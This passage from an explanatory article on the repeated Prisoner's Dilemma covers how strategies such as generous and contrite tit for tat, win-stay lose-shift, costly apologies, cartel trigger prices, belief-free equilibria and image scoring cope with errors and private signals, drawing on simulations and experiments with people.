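Forgiveness rose that far because each agent gained by cooperating more, even after defections, as long as the others' reciprocity exceeded c/b. Reciprocity is how much more likely a partner is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. An extra act of cooperation lowers an agent's payoff by c and later raises it by b times the partner's reciprocity. Selfish learning therefore took the population almost to the point where defecting would no longer lower an agent's payoff.

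Evolution can go past that point. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated donation games in which the cost of cooperating is almost as large as the benefit to the recipient, which leaves little room for forgiveness. Populations typically lost cooperation when reciprocators drifted into being too lenient. A high mutation rate made this worse in populations of 100. In populations of 1,000, it maintained a varied mix of strategies, which slowed the drift toward ALLC. These larger populations cooperated nearly all the time when selection was strong and the mutation rate was between 0.5% and 5%. This result is more hopeful than the endless cycles described earlier, but it depends on how mutation works. Nowak's mutants often had cooperation probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the process worked much less well when he drew those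 probabilities uniformly.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, reported that win-stay, lose-shift (also known as Pavlov) was unexpectedly successful in a later set of simulations. The strategy repeats its last move after getting T or R and switches after getting P or S, so it cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise.

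If Ann and Ben both play this way and Ann defects by mistake, she gets 5 and defects again, while Ben gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake. The pair loses 5 points in total over the mistake and the round of mutual defection, more than the 3 points that two GTFT players with q = 1/3 lose on average.

Win-stay, lose-shift also prevents the drift toward ALLC that weakens TFT. If it defects by accident against ALLC, it gets 5 points and keeps defecting, so ALLC earns less than the rest of the population when errors occur.

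The weakness of win-stay, lose-shift is that it keeps offering cooperation to a constant defector. After being cheated it defects, gets 1 point, switches back and is cheated again, so it averages 0.5 points a round against ALLD, less than GTFT gets at its highest safe rate. ALLD averages (T + P)/2, so win-stay, lose-shift is stable against ALLD only if 2R > T + P. With the payoffs used here, both sides equal 6, and ALLD does as well as a cooperator. If the game may end, defecting is better. At w = 0.9, one deliberate defection gains 2 points and loses an expected 1.8. In a very long donation game, the stability condition is b > 2c.

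Researchers disagree about whether people play this way. Wedekind and Milinski (1996), in *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested it against GTFT. They found that people who had just exploited a cooperator rarely cooperated in the next round, and took this as evidence for win-stay, lose-shift. But Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) point out in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* that the same people also rarely cooperated after mutual defection, when win-stay, lose-shift requires cooperation.

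### How people respond to noisy defections

Fudenberg and colleagues ran an experiment with 384 people at Harvard. Pairs played a donation game with a 7/8 chance of another round, and the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players knew these odds and learned when the computer had changed their own move, but they saw only the move their partner ended up making. Four groups played with benefit-cost ratios of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 4. Two more groups played at a ratio of 4, one with an error rate of 1/16 and one with no errors.

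Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which mix of 20 candidate strategies best explained the last four relationships in each session. They then simulated how each strategy would score against that mix. The table gives the results for an error rate of 1/8.

| b/c | Cooperation in all rounds | Most common cooperative strategy | Share playing ALLD | ALLD's expected payoff | Best payoff among strategies in use |
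|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | TFT (19%) | 29% | 3.73 | 3.73 (ALLD) |
| 2 | 49% | Grim3 (28%) | 17% | 8.53 | 9.03 (Grim2) |
| 2.5 | 61% | Grim3 (24%) | 14% | 11.33 | 14.72 (Two Tits for Two Tats) |
| 4 | 59% | Tit for Two Tats (20%) | 23% | 21.04 | 29.67 (Tit for Two Tats) |

Grim2 cooperates until two consecutive rounds contain a defection by either player, and then defects forever. Grim3 does the same after three such rounds. Two Tits for Two Tats defects twice after its partner defects twice in a row. Fudenberg and colleagues call all three strategies lenient because none of them punishes a first defection. They call a strategy "forgiving" only if it returns to cooperation after punishing, which the Grim strategies never do.

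At ratios of 2 and above, people did not retaliate after a first defection 63% to 67% of the time. Noise was an important reason. At a ratio of 4, they held back 42% of the time when there were no errors, 77% when the error rate was 1/16 and 66% when it was 1/8. Many wrote afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error. *Playing repeated games with large language models* reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 also resumed cooperating after a defection when researchers told it that players sometimes make mistakes.

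At a ratio of 1.5, there was no room for such patience, because even TFT does not deter defection. The next round happens with probability 7/8, and a partner who intends to retaliate raises the chance of an actual defection only from 1/8 to 7/8, an increase of 3/4. Even if the partner always intends to retaliate, a defector therefore loses only 7/8 × 3/4 × b on average, or 0.98c, which is slightly less than the c saved by defecting. By the same calculation, GTFT can forgive up to about 24% of defections at a ratio of 2, 39% at 2.5 and 62% at 4 and still deter defection.

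People let first defections pass more often than these limits allow, yet lenient strategies earned the most of any in use at all three ratios. They succeeded because they were based on more than the previous round. With an error rate of 1/8, a partner who always means to cooperate defects in 12.5% of rounds, but twice in a row only 1.6% of the time. A partner who always means to defect does so twice in a row 77% of the time. Waiting for a second consecutive defection before retaliating therefore avoids punishing most mistakes while still catching most constant defectors.

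A partner who knows the test can still get around it by deliberately alternating between defecting and cooperating. This produces two defections in a row only 11% of the time, and Fudenberg and colleagues found that it beats Tit for Two Tats at every ratio. Grim2 holds up better. At a ratio of 4, it is an equilibrium when the error rate is between about 3% and 28%, but not without errors. Errors make the first defection risky, because an accidental defection in the next round can end cooperation for good.

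Nobody in the four main groups used win-stay, lose-shift, although it is an equilibrium at a ratio of 4. It would have earned only 25.36 at that ratio, compared with 29.01 for TFT, and would have done poorly at the other ratios too.

The experiment is weaker evidence about deliberate exploitation. At a ratio of 4, a strategy that defected first and then played Tit for Two Tats would have beaten every strategy in use, but only by 0.2%. At a ratio of 2, the best such strategy would have earned about 5% more. Fudenberg and colleagues found nobody playing either, and suggest that such strategies don't fit people's intuitions about cooperation. Most players had only about 11 relationships to learn from, so an agent that practised for longer might well find these strategies. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of the study,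 by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, as successful.

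## Contrition and apology after a mistake

Generous and lenient strategies rely on the injured player to restore cooperation, and that player has to guess whether the defection was deliberate. Contrite tit for tat (CTFT), which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, relies instead on the player who defected by mistake, who knows it was an accident. That player accepts one round of retaliation without defecting in return.

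### Keeping track of who is in the wrong

*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) sets out the rules CTFT uses to track who owes whom. Each player has a good or bad standing, which is updated after every round. Cooperating always earns good standing. Defecting earns bad standing unless, before the round, the player's own standing was good and the partner's was bad. CTFT cooperates unless its own standing is good and its partner's is bad.

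Suppose Ann and Ben both play CTFT, and Ann defects by mistake in round 3.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Standing afterwards | Ann's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Both good | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | Ann bad, Ben good | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | Both good | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Both good | 3 | 3 |

Under TFT, Ann would have answered Ben's defection in round 5. Under CTFT she doesn't, because his defection was justified and left him in good standing. The pair loses 2 points in total from the mistake, compared with an average of 3 for two GTFT players who forgive a third of defections and 5 for two win-stay, lose-shift players. GTFT would have to forgive half of all defections to do as well, and a partner could then profit by defecting against it. CTFT deters defection as well as TFT does. A partner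 who deliberately defects once loses as much as it would against TFT, and a constant defector never regains good standing, so CTFT loses only the first round to it.

CTFT is also more stable than TFT, which isn't always the best reply to itself when mistakes occur. Once Ben has retaliated, Ann can expect a further 30 points at w = 0.9 if she cooperates anyway, but only about 26 if she retaliates in turn, as TFT requires. Sugden showed that CTFT is stable when players occasionally make the wrong move, which requires w above 2/3 with the payoffs used here. Mistakes also stop ALLC from spreading through a CTFT population by random drift, because a CTFT player gets 5 points from a partner who is making amends, while ALLC gets only 3.

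Boerlijst and colleagues tested this in simulated populations where strategies could react to standing as well as to moves. One move in a thousand went wrong, and every run started with only ALLD. When the temptation payoff T was 5.5, CTFT or close variants took over in 79 of 100 runs. The other 21 went to Remorse, another strategy based on standing that recovers from mistakes. When T was 3.5, CTFT and its variants took over in 71 of 100 runs, and win-stay, lose-shift in 20. The remaining nine got stuck with a strategy that cooperates only when in bad standing, so its players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

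That is a much steadier outcome than the cycles in populations without mistakes, but the simulation gave every player a correct record of both standings without lowering anyone's payoff. Keeping such a record takes more than remembering recent moves. If two players have been taking turns to defect for more than ten rounds, only the one who started is in the wrong, and a player who remembers just the last ten rounds can't tell who that was.

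### Contrition compared with generosity

In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared three remedies for noise: generosity, contrition, and win-stay, lose-shift. They tested each against the 63 programs from Axelrod's second tournament, with 1% of moves going wrong, according to *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hutter, 2023). Generosity was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrition was even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift did poorly.

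A match between CTFT and plain TFT suggests why CTFT's results depend so heavily on the other strategies in the field. If the CTFT player slips, TFT retaliates once, the CTFT player doesn't retaliate in turn, and both cooperate again. If the TFT player slips, the CTFT player justifiably retaliates, but TFT then copies that retaliation. This puts the TFT player back in bad standing, CTFT retaliates again, and the familiar echo begins. Contrition therefore repairs only the contrite player's own mistakes, and it needs a partner who repairs theirs. Generosity can end the echo whoever started it. Most of the 1980 entrants wrote their programs for a game without errors, so they had no reason to include a way to make amends for a slip.

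Contrition also requires an agent to find out that its own move went wrong. *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)* (Axelrod, 1993) describes a program that runs these 63 rules with adjustable noise and gives each rule its partner's last move and both players' scores. That is enough for a rule to detect that it defected against a cooperator, since a gain of 5 points can only come from doing so. An agent that learns only its partner's move, and not the effect of its own, cannot know when to be contrite.

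### When each side blames the other

So far both players have agreed on what happened. The next table shows two CTFT players after a perception error. Nobody defects in round 2, but Ann thinks Ben did.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann's view | Ben's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Ben cheated | Nothing is wrong |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | She retaliated fairly | Ann cheated |
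| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | Ben cheated again | He retaliated fairly |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | She retaliated fairly | Ann cheated again |

Both follow the rules of standing correctly, and each is waiting for the other to make amends. They average 2.5 points a round, as two TFT players do after a slip. Contrition works only if the player who owes amends knows it, and here neither does.

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from the same error after one round of mutual defection, because it keeps no record of fault. But it does badly against constant defectors, so Boerlijst and colleagues proposed a more cautious version, Prudent Pavlov, which resumes cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It recovers from both kinds of error and is stable if w is above about 0.62 with these payoffs. Against ALLD it cooperates every third round instead of every second, which raises its average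 from 0.5 to 0.67 points. However, a pair of Prudent Pavlov players loses 9 points to each error, more than four times as much as a pair of CTFT players, and Prudent Pavlov also exploits ALLC without limit.

*Don't Look Back in Anger* (Herrera and Kydd, 2023) applies the problem to states that disagree about who started a conflict. Better evidence may not help them, because they often disagree about what counts as a defection. Nobody seriously disputes the sequence of events that led to the First World War, but the Allies held that Germany started it by invading Belgium, while the Germans saw Russia's mobilization as the decisive act.

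Their remedy is to stop asking for amends. One of their strategies retaliates when its partner exploits it but cooperates again after a round of mutual punishment, whoever was at fault. In their evolutionary tournament, Tit for Two Tats, this strategy and a more elaborate relative of it were often the most successful at restoring cooperation between players with conflicting views of the past. They also cite the United States and China, which punished each other after the violence at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and later resumed cooperation without ever agreeing on who had acted wrongly. This case can't show that either government followed such a rule, but it shows that agreement about the past isn't always necessary for cooperation to resume.

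### Why an apology has to cost something

If apologizing carries no penalty, an apology doesn't help a partner tell a mistaken defection from a deliberate one, because a deliberate defector can also claim to have made a mistake. A penalty for each apology helps even if it is the same for everyone, because deliberate defectors incur it more often. If one move in ten comes out as the opposite of what the player intended, a player who always means to cooperate owes an apology in a tenth of rounds, while a player who always means to defect owes one in nine-tenths.

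Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues calculated how many points a player must give up when apologizing in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*. In their model, 100 players meet in pairs for a donation game with c = 1, b = 2 and an average of ten rounds. Before the first round, a player can give up 0.25 points to propose an agreement to always cooperate. Whoever defects first ends the agreement and gives the partner 4 points in compensation. Without apologies, the most successful players generally proposed agreements, kept them, and defected for the rest of the game after an agreement ended.

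The model then lets a player who has defected keep the agreement alive by paying the partner a smaller sum, γ. Leaving aside errors and the cost of proposing, a cheat who defects and apologizes every round gets 2 − γ a round and the honest partner gets γ − 1, whereas two honest players get 1 each. At γ = 0.5, the cheat makes 1.5 points a round and the partner loses 0.5. At γ = 1.5, both make 0.5, so the cheat would earn more by cooperating, and the partner is still better off than if they had never played. To keep cheating from earning more than cooperating, γ must be at least c, the cost of cooperating, which is 1 here.

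The simulations broadly agreed with this calculation. Once γ reached c, the most successful players were those who cooperated, apologized for their mistakes and forgave others who apologized. They did best when γ was between c and the 4 points of compensation. When γ was very high (about 7 points when one move in ten went wrong), players who let the agreement end did better than those who apologized.

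The threshold for γ is slightly higher against cheats who accept agreements but never propose them, because they avoid the cost of proposing. An honest proposer has the advantage over them only if γ exceeds c by three-quarters of that cost, which puts the threshold at about 1.19.

When each player could choose how much to offer and how much to demand, the successful ones settled in roughly the same range. Players who demanded more than they offered always failed. This makes sense, since two such players would reject each other's apologies.

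CTFT's contrition is a costly apology. In this game, a contrite player who cooperates through a round of retaliation gives up the benefit b, which is more than c. The retaliation also wastes a round of cooperation, so a slip followed by contrition loses the pair 2 points in total. A slip followed by a payment loses them only 1, because the payment just moves points from one player to the other. Payment has this advantage only if the players have a way to transfer points. Contrition needs only the next move, whereas the agreements in the model also depend on the 4 points of compensation, which the model assumes defectors will pay.

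Experiments with people suggest the same. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues cite one by Ohtsubo and Watanabe, in which costlier apologies conveyed sincerity better and won forgiveness more often. Another, by Fischbacher and Utikal, found that apologies work by helping to reveal the wrongdoer's intentions. Neither experiment establishes the threshold for people, who may value an apology for reasons unrelated to points.

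### Can cheats use apologies?

Apologies can help cheats, because a defector who would otherwise lose a partner's cooperation can apologize to regain it and then defect again. In the model, when apologies cost little (γ below c), players who repeatedly defected and apologized took over the population, and cooperation fell below the level that agreements had produced without apologies. An agent that accepts such low-cost apologies is therefore less protected from exploitation than one that accepts none.

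Defecting and then apologizing is unprofitable if the apology carries a penalty greater than c, but the injured player has to know c to set that penalty. In practice, the gain from defecting may vary between rounds, and a cheat can save the apology for a round in which that gain exceeds the penalty. Limiting how often a player forgives helps because the limit doesn't depend on knowing the partner's payoffs.

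Hutter gives a precise version of such a limit, although his strategy counts defections and ignores apologies. Longterm TFT begins as plain TFT and counts how often its partner defects after it has cooperated. It then always cooperates as long as that count is less than two standard deviations above the number expected from noise alone, and otherwise returns to TFT. For example, with 1% noise and 400 rounds of cooperation, the expected number of accidental defections is four, and Longterm TFT tolerates seven. A cheat could add about three defections and gain 6 points on a total of about 1,200. In a longer game, the number of extra defections it tolerates grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the share of rounds in which cheating goes unpunished shrinks toward zero.

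Hutter tested the strategy against 239 others at noise levels from 0% to 10%. It outscored both GTFT and CTFT, especially when noise was high, but it could not match the best strategies, which model each partner and exploit its weaknesses. The test assumed that players knew the error rate. Hutter suggests that an agent that doesn't know the rate could estimate it from how often its own moves go wrong, but this would be unfair to an honest partner who makes more mistakes than the agent does.

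## Cooperating when each side sees only its own signals

Suppose several firms have agreed to keep their prices high, and one of them sells less than usual one month. A rival may be offering the firm's customers secret discounts, or customers may just be buying less. The firm sees only its own sales, so it can't tell which. Its rivals see only theirs, so they don't know whether it suspects them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cuts were the greatest obstacle to a cartel in an industry that newcomers cannot enter.

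Contrite tit for tat broke down over a single disagreement of this kind, when Ann thought Ben had defected and he knew he hadn't. In a cartel, such a disagreement can arise in any month.

### Price wars without cheating

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies an easier case, in which all firms have the same imperfect information. Each firm chooses how much to produce and cannot see what the others produce, but they all see the market price, which falls when total output rises and also moves with demand. The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each firm produces its cartel share. When the price drops below it, they all switch for a fixed number of periods to the larger amounts they would choose without a cartel, then return to their cartel shares.

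A firm that secretly overproduces earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely. The cartel holds together if, for every firm, the profit from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from the extra risk of a war. No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms can work this out, because they know their rivals had no reason to cheat. They fight the war anyway, because overproducing would be profitable if low prices didn't trigger wars. Once a war has begun, no firm gains by cutting its output alone.

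These price wars are false alarms that the cartel has to accept to deter cheating. Green and Porter cite a result of Porter's that the cartel does best by giving up some profit in normal periods to make the wars rarer and shorter.

In their numerical example, firms see the price weekly, and each week it has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger. A price war then starts about once a year and lasts ten weeks, so the industry spends a fifth of its time in price wars. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railroads in the 1880s. He used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether changes in demand and costs alone could explain the movements in price and quantity. They could not, and switches between collusion and competition fit the data better.

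That is good evidence of price wars but weaker evidence about what started them, because real cheating would also have driven prices down. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, studied the same cartel, looking for the causes of the wars and for signs of secret price cuts. He also tested a competing theory by Rotemberg and Saloner, in which cartels find it hardest to keep prices up when demand is high. His estimates gave some support to Green and Porter's theory. Predictable changes in demand may also matter. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, used grain prices in Chicago and New York to let the railroads' markups vary with expected demand cycles, unlike Porter's model.

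### Why punishment unravels

The market price is a public signal. Every firm sees it, so they all know when a price war starts and ends. Signals were also public in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, where both players saw the moves the computer carried out. Under private monitoring, each player gets its own imperfect signal of what the other did and doesn't know what the other saw.

A harsh strategy can do badly even when both players see the same signals. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, consider grim trigger, which cooperates until the first bad signal and then defects forever. If one signal in ten is wrong and the chance of another round is 0.9, two grim-trigger players get only 37% of what full cooperation would give them. A false alarm about at least one player occurs in 19% of rounds, and the first one ends cooperation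 for good. The players would do better if they punished only some bad signals.

With private signals, a player may have no reason to punish. Suppose Ann and Ben both play grim trigger in a donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, and 5% of signals are wrong. Both cooperate in round 1, but Ann gets a bad signal. She knows that Ben's strategy begins by cooperating, so the signal must be an error. Ben has probably seen a good signal and is about to cooperate again. If Ann starts defecting now, he will probably notice and defect forever, and she can expect about 3.0 points from then on. If she cooperates for one more round before defecting, she can expect about 4.4, so she should ignore the signal. Ben can work this out too, so he can defect in round 1 without fear of punishment. Ann can reason the same way about Ben, so neither has a reason to cooperate.

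Longer relationships don't solve the problem. *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private* (Compte, 2002) showed that if players are patient enough and never return to cooperation after defecting, they get little more in any equilibrium than they would from mutual defection.

A bad signal means more when Ann isn't sure what kind of partner she has. If one partner in ten plays ALLD and the rest play grim trigger, a bad signal in round 1 raises the chance that Ben is a defector from 10% to 68%. Some theorists have used this idea to build equilibria, choosing the mix of strategies so that players want to punish after a bad signal but not otherwise. These equilibria are awkward to use because players have to keep track of what their partners probably believe. Aoyagi and colleagues note that at w = 0.9, players typically still have too much to lose from punishing. The usual fix is to divide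 the relationship into several separate games and play each one only every few rounds.

### Making the partner indifferent

*The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Piccione, 2002) and Ely and Välimäki (1999) present equilibria in which Ann doesn't have to guess what Ben saw. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) calls an equilibrium belief-free if each player's strategy remains a best reply whatever the partner has seen.

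In the simplest version, a player cooperates with probability p after a good signal and q after a bad one. Ann chooses p and q to make Ben indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating costs him c. It also raises the chance that Ann gets a good signal from ε, the error rate, to 1 − ε, an increase of 1 − 2ε. A good signal makes her more likely to cooperate in the next round by p − q. Her cooperation is worth b to him, and the next round takes place with probability w. Ben is therefore indifferent when

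c = wb(1 − 2ε)(p − q).

With w = 0.9, b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.05, the gap between p and q has to be about 0.41. If Ann always cooperates after a good signal, p = 1 and q is about 0.59. This is generous tit for tat at its highest safe rate of forgiveness. That rate would be 2/3 in this game if there were no errors and no risk of the game ending.

If both play this way, their long-run rate of cooperation x satisfies

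x = q + (p − q)[ε + (1 − 2ε)x],

where the expression in square brackets is the chance of a good signal. The solution is about 0.97. They cooperate in 97% of rounds, although neither ever learns what the other saw.

The gap has to be exactly right because Ben must be willing to cooperate after some signals and to punish after others. If Ann set q at 0.5, he would strictly prefer to cooperate even after bad signals, so he would never punish her. If she set it at 0.7, he would always defect.

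### Weak reasons to follow the strategy

Ben is indifferent, so he has no reason to play the belief-free strategy rather than any other. The table shows average points per round for the player on the left, using the same numbers and assuming the belief-free strategy cooperates in the first round.

| | Against the belief-free strategy | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief-free strategy** | 1.94 | −0.65 |
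| **ALLC** | 1.94 | −1.00 |
| **ALLD** | 1.94 | 0 |

ALLD does as well as any strategy against the belief-free strategy, and it does better against ALLD than the belief-free strategy does, so it earns more in any mixture of the two and takes over. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) proves more generally that, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a short series of invasions can lead from any belief-free equilibrium that involves cooperation to constant defection. The belief-free strategy also loses 0.65 points a round to ALLD, as the second column shows.

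The balance also depends on the exact value of w. At w = 0.95, the gap that makes Ben indifferent falls from 0.41 to 0.39, so if Ann keeps the old values, he strictly prefers to cooperate and stops punishing. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) examines which strategies remain best replies at every sufficiently high w. In a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the players' signals err independently, the only such strategy is to defect in every round.

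An agent that sticks to its rule can avoid much of this by punishing slightly more than the equilibrium requires. At q = 0.5, Ben expects to lose about 0.2 points by defecting once, and two players who both use this rule still cooperate in about 95% of rounds. Their strategies aren't in equilibrium, because either player could gain by never punishing, but only about 0.02 points a round. The danger is the familiar drift toward ALLC, which selection would slightly favour here.

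### What communication adds

Players who can communicate have a better option. In 1998, Compte and, separately, Kandori and Matsushima constructed equilibria in which players tell each other what signals they received, sometimes after a delay. The reports make this private information public, so both players can use it to decide when to punish. According to Heller, each player then does strictly better by choosing the prescribed move, and is indifferent only about whether to report its signals truthfully. He argues that these equilibria are neutrally stable, because any other best reply plays the same moves and differs only in sending false reports. False reporters could therefore still spread by drift, as ALLC can in a population of TFT players. The models also assume that messages arrive without errors.

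Real cartels seem to have valued this kind of information. Aoyagi and colleagues cite work by Harrington and Skrzypacz on cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins, whose members went to great lengths to share their sales figures. The cartels also used sales between members to move profits from one firm to another. Like the paid apologies described earlier, such transfers avoid the losses of a price war.

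Communication is not strictly necessary, though. In *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Matsushima (2004) proved a folk theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma with independent signals, however inaccurate they are. In *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Sugaya (2022) extended the folk theorem to almost all two-player games, provided that each player's signal can take enough different values. The players don't need messages or a shared random device to coordinate. This result is much broader than belief-free strategies allow, since Ely and colleagues found that those strategies are not enough for a folk theorem in most games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma.

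Sugaya's theorem shows that very patient players can cooperate in equilibrium, but like other folk theorems, it doesn't imply that they will. Heller left open whether any method could make cooperation stable without communication when signals are independent. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives an upper limit on how strong incentives to cooperate can be when players have limited patience. The limit depends on both the accuracy of the signals and the players' patience.

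### How people cope with private signals

Aoyagi and colleagues tested whether people find cooperation as difficult as the theory suggests. They had 206 people at New York University play a game equivalent to a donation game with b = 3.8c and a 0.9 chance of another round. Each person played one of three versions. With perfect monitoring, players saw each other's moves. In the other two versions, they instead saw signals of those moves, each with a one in ten chance of being wrong. Both players saw both signals with public monitoring, but only the signal about their partner with private monitoring. After every relationship, players in all three versions learned the full history of moves and signals.

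The table gives results from the 2015 working paper. The first three rows cover the last four relationships in each session.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in round 1 | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Both players make the same move | 72% | 71% | 66% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and getting a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
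| Cooperation after defecting and getting a good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| Estimated share playing ALLD | 31% | 19% | 27% |
| Estimated share playing lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

People cooperated about as much with private signals as with perfect information. Cooperation across all rounds was 12 percentage points lower under private than under public monitoring. Neither this difference nor the rise in lenient strategies from 33% to 51% was statistically significant, but with only four sessions of each version, the experiment could easily have missed real effects. The 2019 journal article also reports cooperation in all three versions, with more lenient and more complex strategies when signals were noisy.

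The mixture of players helps explain why cooperation didn't unravel. Ann could dismiss a bad signal because she was certain that Ben had cooperated. In the private version, 39% of players defected in round 1, so it made sense to react to a bad signal in that round because there was an 85% chance that the partner had defected.

People did not behave as the simple belief-free equilibrium predicts. That equilibrium requires a stronger reaction when signals are noisy, because some reactions will be mistaken. The gap between cooperation rates after good and bad signals should have been 0.29 under perfect monitoring and 0.37 under public and private monitoring. The actual gaps were 0.35 under perfect monitoring, 0.25 under public and 0.30 under private. Under private monitoring, a gap of 0.30 would be too small to deter defection if people reacted only to the latest signal, but many also used earlier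 ones. The comparison also depends on which rounds are included. In round 2 alone, the gap was smallest under perfect monitoring, as predicted, though the differences were not significant.

The most common cooperative strategy under private monitoring is one that Aoyagi and colleagues call Sum2, used by an estimated 20% of players. The player keeps a running score that starts at zero, rises by one after a good signal, falls by one after a bad signal, and stays between −2 and 2. The player cooperates unless the score is below zero. After a few good rounds, it takes three bad signals in a row to make the player defect, so an established partner is rarely punished for an error.

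Sum2 has the same loophole as Tit for Two Tats. A partner who cooperates first and then alternates between defecting and cooperating would keep the score moving between 0 and 1, so without errors Sum2 would never retaliate. With c = 1, the partner would average 3.3 points a round and Sum2 0.9, compared with 2.8 each for steady cooperation. Errors would sometimes push the score below zero and reduce the partner's gain.

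## Refusing to help a defector without losing one's reputation

Direct retaliation works only if the two players will meet again. People who meet only once can still cooperate if each helps those who have helped others, because a cheat then loses the help of strangers who have heard about the cheating. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. An agent that relies on it has to refuse to help defectors, but a refusal looks like a defection to onlookers who don't know the reason.

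### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled this with one-off donation games in which one player, the donor, decides whether to help the other. Helping raises the donor's image score by one, refusing lowers it by one, and everyone knows everyone else's score. A player with strategy k helps anyone whose score is at least k, and players leave offspring in proportion to the points they earn.

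In one simulation with 100 players and b = 10c, each player played an average of only 2.5 games per generation, so hardly anyone met the same partner twice. After 166 generations, everyone used the strategy k = 0, which helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused. With occasional mutations, the population went through the same cycle as in the repeated game, with discriminators (players who help only those with a good enough score) in place of TFT. Cooperation lasted much longer when Nowak and Sigmund left out the unconditional cooperators.

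They also solved a simpler version with two scores, good and bad, where a player's score depends only on their last decision as a donor. If everyone knows all the scores, discriminators keep defectors out of a cooperative population as long as the discriminators' share is above c(2 − w)/(bw), which is about 24% when b = 5c and w = 0.9. If scores are not always known, cooperation can be stable only if donors know the recipient's score with a probability above c/b. This condition is harder to meet in large groups, where donors are less likely to know the recipient's score. In simulations where about ten onlookers saw each game, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20 but only 18% of a population of 100.

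Under image scoring, a discriminator who refuses to help a defector lowers her own score, a flaw Nowak and Sigmund noticed themselves. Suppose b = 5 and c = 1, and Ann meets Dan, whom everyone knows to be a defector. If she refuses to help him, she saves 1 point, but her score becomes bad and the next discriminator she meets refuses to help her, which loses her 5. If discriminators are common, she does better by helping Dan, so unconditional cooperators earn more than discriminators when defectors are also present. With w = 0.9 again, this holds when discriminators exceed the same 24% of the population. When they are rarer, a good score brings in too little help to make up for the points lost by helping defectors.

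Mistakes cause the same trouble even without defectors. If Ann means to help someone but fails by accident, Ben refuses her because of her bad score, Carl then refuses Ben, and so on, like the echo in tit for tat but passed from person to person. Unconditional cooperators never refuse anyone, so selection favours them when most players are discriminators, whereas without errors or defectors they could spread only by drift. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026), Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) and Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) were among those who showed that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once such errors occur. *A tale of two defectors*, Panchanathan and Boyd's paper, also showed that a rule based on standing can keep cooperation stable despite these errors.

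### Judging a refusal by who was refused

Image scoring uses only first-order information, which is whether the donor helped. Standing, which contrite tit for tat applies to two players, also uses second-order information, which is the reputation of the person the donor helped or refused. Rules that use second-order information can excuse a justified defection, which is a refusal to help someone with a bad reputation. The table shows the reputation a donor gets under four rules, as Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) define them in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*.

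| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| **Simple standing** | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| **Stern judging** | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| **Shunning** | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under simple standing, Ann can refuse to help Dan and keep both c and her good reputation. An unconditional cooperator has an equally good reputation but gives up c every time it meets someone like Dan, so it ends up with a lower payoff than the discriminators. Stern judging puts it at a further disadvantage because anyone who helps Dan gets a bad reputation. Under shunning, Ann gets a bad reputation whether or not she helps Dan.

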